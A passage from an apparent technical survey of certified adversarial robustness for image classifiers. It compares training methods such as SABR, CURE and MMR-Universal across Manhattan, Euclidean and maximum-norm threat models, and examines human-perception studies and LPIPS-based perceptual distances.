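Suppose an image has two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.3, and each can change by up to ε = 0.1. The first layer computes their sum, which lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and their difference, which lies between 0 and 0.4. ReLU changes neither interval. If the second layer adds the two results, the method gives an interval from 0.6 to 1.4. But the sum plus the difference is twice the first pixel, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The method's lower bound is too low because it adds the lowest sum, which requires the second pixel to be 0.2, to the lowest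 difference, which requires it to be 0.4. If the label depended on the total staying above 0.7, the classifier would be robust, but the method would fail to prove it.

A maximum-norm ball is a box, so the starting intervals describe exactly the inputs an attacker can choose. After the first linear layer, each unit's interval has an exact half-width of ε times the sum of the absolute values of that unit's weights. This sum is the same dual norm as in the margin certificate.

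This method works badly for Euclidean balls. The smallest box around a Euclidean ball of radius 0.5 allows every colour value to change by 0.5 at once, and on CIFAR-10 its corners are at a Euclidean distance of 27.7 from the centre. No classifier can certify boxes of this size around two images with different labels, because the pixel-by-pixel average of any two images lies in both boxes.

The intervals widen from layer to layer, so the network needs training that keeps them narrow. The usual loss is

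ln(1 + Σ exp(uᵢ − l)),

where l is the lower limit of the correct class's score and uᵢ is the upper limit of the score of each other class i. This is an upper bound on the loss an attacker can cause. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at the worst image that an attack finds, which is a lower bound.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that training on the upper bound alone reduces ordinary accuracy, while adversarial training produces networks that are hard to verify. Replacing the intervals with tighter bounds has consistently produced worse networks, which other researchers attribute to a less smooth training objective. The leading methods therefore mix the two losses.

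One of them, SABR, attacks the image within a slightly smaller ball and then propagates a small box around the perturbed image. The loss is therefore not a guaranteed upper bound, so a separate program, called a verifier, has to certify the network after training.

Melis and colleagues propose a different mixture, AD-CERT. They first train a teacher network adversarially, then train a student network with a two-term loss. The first term trains the student to give an attacked image the class probabilities that the teacher gives the original, and the second is the interval loss above. They report the best certified accuracy among current training methods on several benchmarks, and up to 5.4 percentage points more than a version in which the student copies the teacher's features instead of its outputs. They consider only the maximum norm, which they describe as standard in certified training.

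### Layers designed for one norm

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing any Euclidean length, so an orthogonal layer has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. ReLU never increases a distance either, so a network built from both has a constant of at most 1. The √2 certificate that Singla and colleagues start from requires this bound. Trockman and Kolter keep convolutional layers orthogonal with the Cayley transform. For any matrix A whose transpose is −A, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ is orthogonal, so the layer stays orthogonal as training adjusts A.

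Orthogonal layers give little protection in the maximum norm. A rotation can turn a change of s in every coordinate into a change of s√d in a single one, so an orthogonal layer's Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm can be as large as √d. On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, and multiplying the constants of several layers gives a useless bound. Converting the network's final Euclidean radius to a maximum-norm radius divides it by √d only once.

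Networks based on maximum-norm distance, introduced by Zhang and colleagues, replace the weighted sum in each unit with

‖x − w‖_∞ + b,

where x is the input to the unit and w is a list of learned values. By the triangle inequality, a change to x cannot alter this distance by more than the change's own maximum norm. Every layer therefore has a maximum-norm Lipschitz constant of 1, however many layers there are, and half the score gap is a certified radius. Each unit resembles a prototype in a maximum-norm classifier. Its value depends on only one coordinate of x at a time, the one that differs most from w, so each training image adjusts only one of the unit's learned values. This probably makes such networks harder to train.

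### One comparison in three norms

Pfrommer and colleagues tested classifiers designed for different norms on the same four two-class tasks: distinguishing handwritten 3s from 8s, shirts from T-shirts, CIFAR-10 cats from dogs, and one family of malware from other files. They compared their feature-convex networks with three kinds of randomized smoothing, the verifier α,β-CROWN, and one specialized method per norm. The specialized methods were the orthogonal networks for the Euclidean norm and the distance-based networks for the maximum norm. They adjusted each classifier's threshold so that its ordinary accuracy was the same on both classes.

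In the Manhattan norm, the feature-convex networks had certified radii similar to or larger than those of every other method on all four tasks. In the Euclidean and maximum norms, their radii were comparable to those of the specialized methods but were not the largest. Certifying a cat or dog image took about 2 milliseconds with a feature-convex network, 44 milliseconds with the orthogonal network, and nearly 6 seconds with Gaussian smoothing. Only α,β-CROWN produced comparable Manhattan certificates, but it took 9 seconds to check a single radius and needed a smaller network.

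The maximum-norm distance network worked on images of digits and clothing, but it did not significantly outperform random guessing on images of cats and dogs, so Pfrommer and colleagues left it out of that comparison. This single attempt, by researchers who had not designed the architecture, does not show that such networks cannot learn to classify photographs.

The feature-convex design also restricts what a network learns in practice. Without the first processing step, which appends absolute values to the input, the network labelled only 73.4% of the cat and dog training images correctly. Pfrommer and colleagues tried to reconstruct each cat image as a weighted average of all the dog images, and each dog image from the cat images, and failed every time. This implies that some network of this kind fits the training set perfectly, but they did not find a way to train one.

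### What two certificates imply about a third norm

A network might instead have certificates in two norms, for example one for a Manhattan ball of radius ε₁ and one for a maximum-norm ball of radius ε_∞ around the same image, where neither ball contains the other. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein ask how large a Euclidean ball is then safe.

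Without further information, the safe region is only the union of the two balls. To leave both, a change needs one entry of at least ε_∞ and a sum of absolute entries of at least ε₁. The shortest such change has one entry equal to ε_∞ and spreads the remaining ε₁ − ε_∞ evenly over the other d − 1 entries. The guaranteed Euclidean radius is its length,

√(ε_∞² + (ε₁ − ε_∞)²/(d − 1)).

On MNIST, where images have 784 pixels, a Manhattan certificate of radius 1 and a maximum-norm certificate of radius 0.1 together guarantee a Euclidean radius of 0.105. The maximum-norm certificate alone guarantees 0.1, so the Manhattan certificate adds almost nothing.

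A linear classifier gives a much larger guarantee, which covers the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest convex region that contains both. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of points in the balls, and its score is the same weighted average of their scores. If the score is positive throughout both balls, it is therefore positive throughout the hull.

The margin formula gives the size of the Euclidean ball inside the hull. Let the classifier have margin m and weights w. The Manhattan certificate means that the largest absolute weight is at most m/ε₁, and the maximum-norm certificate means that the absolute weights sum to at most m/ε_∞. The squared Euclidean length of w is never more than the largest absolute weight times the sum, so it is at most m²/(ε₁ε_∞). The Euclidean radius is m divided by the length of w, so it is at least

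√(ε₁ε_∞).

With radii of 1 and 0.1, this is 0.316, about three times the guarantee from the union. It is also the largest guarantee possible with these radii, as an example shows. A classifier with margin 1 and a weight of 1 on each of ten pixels has exactly these radii, and changing each of those pixels by 0.1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.316 to the decision boundary.

The same argument gives a p-norm radius of at least ε₁^(1/p) × ε_∞^(1 − 1/p) for every p between 1 and infinity. Croce and Hein prove the exact value, which equals this bound when ε₁/ε_∞ is a whole number and is otherwise slightly larger. It does not depend on the number of dimensions, d. The hull's advantage over the union is greatest when ε₁/ε_∞ is √d, where it reaches a factor of 3.8 on MNIST and 5.3 on CIFAR-10.

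A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it computes a single linear function as long as no unit switches between zero and a positive value. Every image therefore lies in a region with flat faces, and crossing a face switches one unit. Within the region, the decision boundary for each rival class is also flat. Dividing a unit's value before ReLU by the dual norm of its slope gives the distance to its face, and the same calculation with a margin gives the distance to a decision boundary. If all these surfaces are at least ρ₁ away in the Manhattan norm and ρ_∞ away in the maximum norm, none of them cuts into the hull, and the image has a Euclidean radius of at least √(ρ₁ρ_∞).

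### Training for the Manhattan and maximum norms together

Croce and Hein based a training method, MMR-Universal, on this theorem. For each training image, the loss penalizes nearby faces and decision boundaries by max(0, 1 − distance/γ), where γ is a target distance. The method applies this penalty once with Manhattan distances and once with maximum-norm distances. It has no separate Euclidean term because the theorem links the Euclidean radius to the other two.

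The experiments tested small convolutional networks on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. They measured robustness to the union of three balls, one each in the Manhattan, Euclidean and maximum norms. An image counted as certified only if the network classified it correctly and a proof covered all three balls. The radii, in that order, were 1, 0.3 and 0.1 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST; 3, 0.2 and 4/255 for German traffic signs; and 2, 0.1 and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The last column gives the best certified accuracy among ten networks trained by other methods.

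| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Best other network, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.0% | 87.6% | 79.2% | 0.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.4% | 56.5% | 47.1% | 13.2% |
| Traffic signs | 84.0% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.0% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 2.0% |

Two existing verifiers compute the certified accuracies, because the hull formula applies only inside one linear region. Pushing the region's faces farther away still helps these verifiers, which work best when few units can switch on or off.

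The other networks were less fragile than the last column suggests. On CIFAR-10, a network trained by Wong and Kolter's method for the maximum norm had no certified accuracy on the union, but it still classified 48.1% of the images correctly under attack, compared with 36.2% for MMR-Universal. So MMR-Universal made the network easier to certify, but possibly less robust. The evidence for MMR-Universal is stronger on traffic signs, where its certified accuracy of 47.6% was higher than the accuracy under attack of any network trained for a single norm. Only a network trained adversarially against all three norms did better under attack, at 54.8%, and it had no certificate.

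### CURE: training for the Euclidean and maximum norms

Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) present CURE, a family of training methods, in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*. They describe it as the first deterministic framework for certified robustness in several norms, although MMR-Universal was also deterministic and certified the union of three balls. CURE trains networks against Euclidean and maximum-norm changes to the input, and the tests also include a Manhattan ball.

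The maximum-norm loss is that of SABR. Jiang and colleagues use the same idea for the Euclidean norm. They find an adversarial image with steps in the Euclidean gradient direction, then propagate a small box around it. They chose the box's half-width by experiment, and the best value was 0.001% of the allowed radius, compared with 10% to 70% for the maximum norm. At a Euclidean radius of 0.5, the box lets each colour value change by about a thousandth of a grey level, so the interval loss almost equals the ordinary loss at the attacked image.

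This Euclidean training still gave a certified accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, compared with 10.2% for standard adversarial training. Boxes this small can hardly explain the difference, which probably comes from other parts of the training procedure.

Three versions of CURE combine the two losses in simple ways:

- CURE-Joint minimizes a weighted sum of them for every image.
- CURE-Max uses whichever is larger for the image.
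- CURE-Random applies one loss to half of each batch and the other loss to the rest, which roughly halves the cost of the attacks and the bounds.

CURE-Scratch adds two refinements to CURE-Max. The first, bound alignment, applies to images that the interval method already certifies in one norm. It compares the margins by which the correct class outscores each wrong class under perturbations in the two norms, and penalizes any mismatch between the two patterns. The second, gradient projection, trains one copy of the network for ordinary accuracy and another for certification in each epoch. It then mixes part of the ordinary update to a layer into the certified one if the two updates point in broadly the same direction. CURE-Finetune starts from a network already trained for the maximum norm and applies bound alignment for a fifth as many epochs.

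### The trade-off between norms

Jiang and colleagues analyze the trade-off by splitting the union error into two parts. The first is the error under attack in the norm where that error is higher. The second is the share of images that are robust in this norm but not in the other. If a classifier fails on 40% of images in each norm, the union error ranges from 40%, when the same images fail in both, to 80%, when no image fails in both. Their verbal description of the split is correct, but their formula for the second part requires only that at least one change in the first norm be harmless, when it should require that all changes be harmless.

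The justification given for bound alignment is an upper bound on the union error, but the first step of the derivation looks wrong. That step applies an inequality about ordinary error to error under attack. It would imply that a classifier with the lowest possible ordinary loss also has the lowest possible error under attack in the weaker norm. The earlier task with one strong feature and many weak ones is a counterexample, because relying on the weak features improves ordinary accuracy but makes the classifier vulnerable to tiny maximum-norm changes. Bound alignment therefore has to be judged by its experimental results.

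Those results suggest that it works for a different reason than the analysis gives. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radii, each of the five CURE versions had a union accuracy only 0.9 to 4.0 points below its accuracy in its weakest norm. Mismatched failures were therefore a small part of the union error, and most of the possible gain was in raising accuracy in the weakest norm. Bound alignment raised Euclidean certified accuracy from 19.5% to 25.4%, while maximum-norm certified accuracy barely changed, from 33.9% to 33.8%. Union accuracy rose from 16.8% to 23.6%, and gradient projection raised it further to 26.3%.

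Jiang and colleagues tested whether attacks in one norm also fall within the other norm's ball. They attacked an ordinarily trained MNIST network and found that none of the 9,984 maximum-norm attacks lay in the Euclidean ball of radius 0.5, and only about 1% of the Euclidean attacks lay in the maximum-norm ball of radius 0.1. Croce and Hein had found every Euclidean attack inside the same maximum-norm ball, but their Euclidean radius was 0.3. A change of length 0.3 must be spread over at least nine pixels to alter none of them by more than 0.1, and a change of length 0.5 over at least 25. The overlap between two threat models therefore depends on their radii as well as their norms.

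### Results for the union of three balls

Jiang and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network and certified it with α,β-CROWN, which bounds each unit by linear functions of the input and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. The table gives certified accuracy on the union of the three balls and lists their radii in the order Manhattan, Euclidean, maximum. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs and TinyImageNet has 200.

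| Dataset and radii | Trained for maximum norm only | Trained for Euclidean norm only | Best CURE version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 94.9% | 2.6% | 97.5% (Scratch) |
| MNIST: 2, 1, 0.3 | 38.5% | 0.0% | 70.5% (Scratch) |
| CIFAR-10: 0.5, 0.25, 2/255 | 60.3% | 5.8% | 61.2% (Scratch) |
| CIFAR-10: 1, 0.5, 8/255 | 3.5% | 0.0% | 29.3% (Finetune) |
| CIFAR-100: 0.5, 0.25, 2/255 | 14.8% | 2.4% | 30.4% (Scratch) |
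| TinyImageNet: 72/255, 36/255, 1/255 | 12.9% | 2.9% | 23.5% (Random) |

CURE's largest gains in union accuracy over training for the maximum norm are 32.0 percentage points on MNIST, 25.8 on CIFAR-10 and 10.6 on TinyImageNet. The paper's abstract presents these gains as if they were the union accuracies themselves.

The networks trained only for the Euclidean norm had almost no certificates in the maximum norm. On CIFAR-10, the corners of the maximum-norm ball of radius 8/255 are at a Euclidean distance of 1.74, more than three times the radius used in training. It is harder to explain why the network trained for the maximum norm at 8/255 had a certified accuracy of 36.3% in that norm but only 6.0% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. The network could be fragile, as in the concentric-spheres example, or the proof could be loose for Euclidean changes, and the certified figures alone cannot distinguish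 the two.

At the smaller CIFAR-10 radii, the three norms hardly conflicted. The network trained for the maximum norm had a certified accuracy of 60.3% both in that norm and on the union of the three balls, so every image certified in the maximum norm was also certified in the other two. CURE-Scratch's certified accuracy on the union was 0.9 points higher (nine more of the 1,000 images tested) because it did slightly better in the maximum norm. Its ordinary accuracy was 76.0%, against 79.2% for the network trained for the maximum norm.

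At the larger CIFAR-10 radii, CURE's gain is far too big to be chance, but ordinary accuracy is lower. CURE-Finetune reached 29.3% on the union with an ordinary accuracy of 40.2%, down from 51.8%. CURE-Scratch may be the better compromise, with 26.3% on the union and 49.5% ordinary accuracy.

The comparison on TinyImageNet is less precise because Jiang and colleagues ran certification on only 170 images. CURE-Random's lead over CURE-Scratch, 23.5% to 22.4%, is a difference of two images. On TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100, the best CURE networks beat the specialized network in the maximum norm, by 6.5 and 4.2 points respectively. Either the Euclidean loss helps in the maximum norm too, or the specialized networks were not as good as they could have been.

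On MNIST at the larger radii, CURE-Scratch certified 89.4% of images in the maximum norm and 85.9% in the Euclidean norm, but 71.5% in the Manhattan norm, which was not part of its training. Jiang and colleagues think their approach could extend to Manhattan training, but they note that certificates in this norm are looser and take more computation.

MNIST also allows a direct comparison with MMR-Universal, because each ball in the first row of the table is at least as large as the corresponding ball in Croce and Hein's test. CURE-Scratch certified 97.5% at these radii, while MMR-Universal certified 79.2% at its slightly easier ones. The network trained only for the maximum norm reached 94.9%, whereas Croce and Hein's maximum-norm networks had certified nothing on the union. The newer networks are larger and their verifier is stronger, so much of the apparent conflict between norms on MNIST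 may have come from loose proofs. The CIFAR-10 results cannot be compared in this way, because Croce and Hein used a Manhattan radius of 2 and a Euclidean radius of 0.1, while Jiang and colleagues used 0.5 and 0.25.

### Changes outside all three balls

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether training in two norms helps against changes too large for any small p-norm ball. In one test, an attacker could replace a 2 × 2 patch of pixels. On CIFAR-10 such a patch has 12 colour values, so the change can have a Manhattan norm of up to 12 and a maximum norm of up to 1. Networks trained for one norm had a certified accuracy of 0% on CIFAR-10, while CURE-Random reached 16.0% and CURE-Scratch 10.1%. But CURE-Joint and CURE-Max stayed at 0.2% or below, so training in two norms was not enough by itself. On MNIST, CURE-Scratch reached 77.4%, compared with 68.9% after maximum-norm training.

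For small rotations, shears and changes of scale or contrast on CIFAR-10, average certified accuracy was 28.1% after maximum-norm training and between 32.0% and 34.9% for the four CURE versions tested. The paper credits CURE-Scratch with the best average, but in its own results CURE-Joint has the highest, at 34.9% compared with 32.9% for CURE-Scratch. Three networks trained for geometric changes had certified accuracies of only 1.6% to 21.5% on the union of the norm balls at the smaller radii, compared with 61.2% for CURE-Scratch.

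### Certified accuracies by norm

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results for each norm separately. The smoothing results come from Blum and colleagues (2020) for the maximum norm and Yang and colleagues (2020) for the Manhattan norm. The other results are for networks that Jiang and colleagues trained in a single norm, which for the Manhattan rows was the Euclidean norm.

| Norm | Radius | Network trained in one norm | Earlier smoothing result |
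|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 2/255 | 60.3% | 62.6% |
| Maximum | 8/255 | 36.3% | |
| Euclidean | 0.25 | 71.2% | |
| Euclidean | 0.5 | 56.6% | |
| Manhattan | 0.5 | 81.7% | 70% |
| Manhattan | 1 | 75.8% | 59% |

In the maximum norm at 2/255, the converted Gaussian certificate from 2020 is still slightly ahead of the SABR network. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong and Jiang and colleagues certified only 1,000 images. Smoothing at the noise level used for the 2020 certificate could not certify anything at 8/255, where interval-based training has a clear advantage.

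In the Euclidean norm, Jiang and colleagues compare their training with a 2023 Lipschitz network by Hu and colleagues, which had certified accuracies of 69.5% at radius 0.25 and 52.2% at radius 0.5. Jiang and colleagues lead by 1.7 points at the smaller radius and 4.4 points at the larger one. With 1,000 images, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points, so the first lead is weak evidence and the second is more convincing. The Lipschitz network also provides its certificate with the prediction, while the network trained by Jiang and colleagues needs a separate verifier.

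The Manhattan and maximum-norm radii allow changes of very different sizes, so the percentages do not show that robustness is easier to achieve in the Manhattan norm. A Manhattan radius of 1 lets an attacker change one colour value from zero to full brightness, or all 3,072 values by a twelfth of a grey level each. A maximum-norm radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by eight grey levels at once. The same network scores 75.8% at a Manhattan radius of 1, 56.6% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 and 0% at a maximum-norm radius of 8/255. Jiang and colleagues took these radii from earlier papers and checked only that none of the three sets of allowed changes contained another.

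## Human judgement and perceptual distances as a test of the p-norm

Researchers often take the norm from earlier papers too. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured attacks with a p-norm on pixels. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that p-norms match human perception. A norm ball matches perception if it contains exactly the images that people judge to be the same as the original.

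A norm ball around an image leaves out many images that look the same. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give the example of two CIFAR-10 photographs, a dog and a horse, that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. The altered pictures are at least 15.8 from the originals in Euclidean distance, more than 30 times the radius of 0.5 common in certified training. Attackers can exploit such images. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes an altered photograph that looks natural but lies far outside the original's certified ball. A smoothed classifier mislabels it with a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original.

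### Labels at a fixed distance

Sharif and colleagues tested whether the balls also contain images that look different. They asked 399 people recruited online to label 25 small images each. One group saw unaltered images, and another saw adversarial images designed to fool a network but not people. A third group saw images meant to fool people as well, at a similar distance from the originals. To make these, a member of the team redrew a few pixels of the digits by hand, and an algorithm searched for changes to the photographs that gave a low structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares brightness, contrast and local structure. The table gives the average share of correct labels.

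| Distance from the original | Unaltered | Designed to fool the network | Designed to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 35 to 38 of 784 pixels changed, MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Euclidean distance 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Maximum-norm distance 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

So at the same distance, one change can leave a picture recognizable while another makes it look like something else. But the distances for photographs are large. The Euclidean distance of 6 is 12 times the radius of 0.5, and the maximum-norm distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual radius of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds. Their experiment therefore does not show that the balls certified on CIFAR-10 contain mislabelled images.

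### The point at which people notice a change

Sen and colleagues studied smaller changes. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a change to a photograph step by step, and stopped when they could just see a difference. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed every attention check. Each judged ten kinds of change to three photographs.

One comparison rules out every p-norm as a measure of how visible a change is. If a change moves *s* colour values by *a* grey levels each, its p-norm is *a* × *s*^(1/*p*). If a p-norm measured visibility, two changes to the same number of values would therefore become visible at the same *a*, whatever *p* is. The median *a* at which participants noticed a change was 62 for 288 red values scattered over a picture of a cat, but 37 for 288 red values around the cat's eyes.

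The type of change matters as well as its location. When every colour value in a picture of a macaw shifted by the same amount, participants noticed the change at a median Euclidean distance of 17.3, with values scaled from 0 to 1. They noticed an adversarial pattern at 4.1. A Euclidean ball large enough to contain all the invisible uniform changes would also contain many visible adversarial ones.

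No measure fitted the judgements well, but the 3-norm varied least across the changes that people could only just see. This ranking of norms is tentative because it rests on only three photographs. Certificates rarely target the 3-norm, but by the general conversion rule, a Euclidean certificate of radius r covers a 3-norm radius of r/d^(1/6), which is r/3.8 on CIFAR-10 and r/7.3 on ImageNet.

Two other studies found a mismatch. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty people picked the images closest to an original, and their ranking differed from the ranking by Manhattan distance. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected human ratings of adversarial images and reported that p-norms do not correlate with them.

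### Certified balls that contain other digits

A visible change to an image is a problem for a certificate only if it changes the correct label. When that happens inside the certified ball, the certificate guarantees a wrong answer for the changed image. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls such an image an invariance adversarial example, meaning that people give it a new label but the classifier keeps the old one.

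They made these examples from MNIST digits without using any classifier. For each digit, their algorithm slightly rotates and shifts training images of other classes, finds the closest one, and moves the digit towards it as far as the norm limit allows. They also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label.

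| Limit on the change | Automated attack | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Maximum norm, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network by Zhang and colleagues that had a certified accuracy of 87% at a maximum-norm radius of 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated examples at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The certification proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label remains right everywhere within the radius.

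A radius of 0.4 is extreme, since at 0.5 an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey. The results at 0.3, a standard radius for MNIST, are more troubling. If a quarter of the digits can become other digits within that radius, a classifier that always agreed with people could have a certified accuracy of at most about 75%. The CURE-Scratch network of Jiang and colleagues reached 89.4% at 0.3, so some of its certificates probably cover images that people would label differently. The estimate of a quarter comes from only 50 digits, but the automated attack gives a similar figure.

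Robust training made networks agree with people less often. On the successful automated examples with maximum-norm changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained against attacks of that size never did. Agreement also fell steadily as Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against larger changes.

These networks still do well on the MNIST test set because its digits are so uniform. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and is hard to alter within the norm limit, but it is little help in identifying handwritten digits in general. Training on rotated and shifted digits made such shortcuts less useful and improved agreement with people. Networks trained on these digits to resist large changes still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

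There is less evidence for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a Euclidean change of 19, and they cite a maximum-norm change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain. Both changes exceed the radii that researchers usually certify, which go up to about 3 in the Euclidean norm on ImageNet and 8/255 in the maximum norm on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues expect the conflict to appear on photographs once networks withstand larger changes.

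They also prove that a perfect distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance and one labelled example per class, choosing the nearest example would classify every image correctly. A certificate requires a much weaker condition, that a small ball around each image contain no images of other classes, so the theorem does not rule out useful perceptual distances.

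### LPIPS

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), introduced by Zhang, Isola and colleagues in 2018, compares two images by the activations they produce in a fixed neural network. At each position (h, w) in layer l, the network produces a list of activations, one per channel. Let ĝ(x) be this list for image x, divided by its Euclidean length. The LPIPS distance between images x and y is given by

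d(x, y)² = Σ_l 1/(H_l W_l) Σ_{h,w} ‖w_l ⊙ (ĝ_{l,h,w}(x) − ĝ_{l,h,w}(y))‖₂²,

where H_l and W_l are the layer's height and width, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The weights w_l come from training on human judgements of similarity.

In the unweighted version, every weight is 1. Divide each normalized list by √(H_l W_l), and join all the lists into one long vector φ(x). The formula then adds up the squared differences between the entries of φ(x) and φ(y), so

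d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖₂.

Unweighted LPIPS is therefore ordinary Euclidean distance, measured between normalized activations instead of pixels.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use this distance to define a threat model in which the attacker may make any change that keeps the LPIPS distance below a bound. To test the distance against human judgement, they showed people an original and an altered image for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers covering seven kinds of attack. Across these attacks, the average LPIPS distance, computed with the AlexNet network, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different.

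This result seems to conflict with the findings of Sen and colleagues, who also rejected distances between network features. But they used only the last hidden layer of the Inception V3 network and made their adversarial images by attacking that same network, which probably inflated the feature distances. The correlation of 0.94 is also between averages over groups of images, so it does not show that LPIPS ranks individual images correctly.

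### Training against perceptual attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a network trained against attacks within an LPIPS ball should also resist kinds of attack not used in training. They found that equally visible attacks of different kinds lie at similar LPIPS distances but at very different p-norm distances. A p-norm ball large enough to include all of them would be too large to train on. Their method, perceptual adversarial training, therefore bounds the attacks by LPIPS distance instead of a p-norm.

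The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The spatial attack bends the image slightly, and the recolouring attack shifts its colours. "All four" is the share of images classified correctly under every attack in the preceding four columns.

| Trained against | No attack | Maximum norm, 8/255 | Euclidean, 1 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four | LPIPS, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
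| Euclidean norm | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| LPIPS from AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Perceptual training gave the highest accuracy against all four attacks together, although it used none of them. However, it gave lower accuracy on unaltered images, and it was less robust in each p-norm than training for that specific norm. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a perceptually trained network kept 32.5% accuracy against five kinds of attack together, compared with 12.3% after Euclidean training. All these figures were measured by running attacks, so they are not proven guarantees of robustness.

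### A certificate in LPIPS

Voráček and Hein used a nearest prototype classifier to obtain what they believe are the first certificates in LPIPS. Because the unweighted distance is Euclidean, they could place the prototypes among the activation vectors φ(x) and reuse their Euclidean certificate. They also excluded activations that an attacker cannot produce, since every normalized list has a fixed length and AlexNet's activations are never negative. This made the certified radii much larger.

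On CIFAR-10, the prototype classifier was 80.3% accurate without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 40.5%. Voráček and Hein compare it with the perceptually trained network of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose accuracy fell from 71.6% to 9.8% under an attack with an LPIPS bound of 0.5. The prototype classifier was 70.3% accurate under the same kind of attack, so its true robust accuracy is between 40.5% and 70.3%.

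The classifier has an advantage in this test. It chooses labels by distances between AlexNet activations, and the threat model limits how far an attacker can move those same activations. But nothing limits how far a small change to the pixels can move them, and Voráček and Hein found that the robustness did not transfer to p-norm attacks:

| Maximum-norm radius | Accuracy under attack | Euclidean radius | Accuracy under attack |
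|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 49% | 0.14 | 51% |
| 2/255 | 23% | 0.25 | 29% |
| 4/255 | 2% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 1 | 0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues' network kept 28.7% accuracy at a maximum-norm radius of 8/255 and 33.3% at a Euclidean radius of 1, even though it was far weaker against LPIPS attacks. Its resistance to other attacks may therefore come from adversarial training of the network rather than from robustness to LPIPS attacks. Voráček and Hein leave open whether the LPIPS threat model leads to robustness against other attacks.

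Their figures also show a weakness in LPIPS. At 4/255, attacks changed the predicted label of nearly every image, including most of the 40.5% with certificates. Since the certificates are valid, the attacks must have moved those certified images beyond the certified LPIPS radius, even though no colour value changed by more than four grey levels. The LPIPS ball therefore leaves out many images that show the same thing as the original, as p-norm balls also do.

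### Fooling and certifying perceptual metrics

Attackers can also target a perceptual metric directly. In the usual test, the metric is used to pick which of two variants is closer to a reference image, and the correct answer is the variant that people chose. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, attacked the reference image in the NIGHTS test set. They compared metrics based on two widely used image networks, CLIP and DINO, with versions adversarially trained in the maximum norm.

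| Metric | No attack | Maximum norm, 4/255 | Euclidean, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 85.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| CLIP, adversarially trained with labels | 91.0% | 79.1% | 79.7% |
| DINO (ViT-B/16) | 90.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 90.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so an attacker can make the ordinary metrics choose the wrong variant almost every time. Adversarial training prevented most of these errors and also improved agreement with people on unaltered images. The gain in robustness was much smaller on BAPPS, a test set of small image patches, where the adversarially trained DINO metric fell from 74.4% to 23.7% under the maximum-norm attack.

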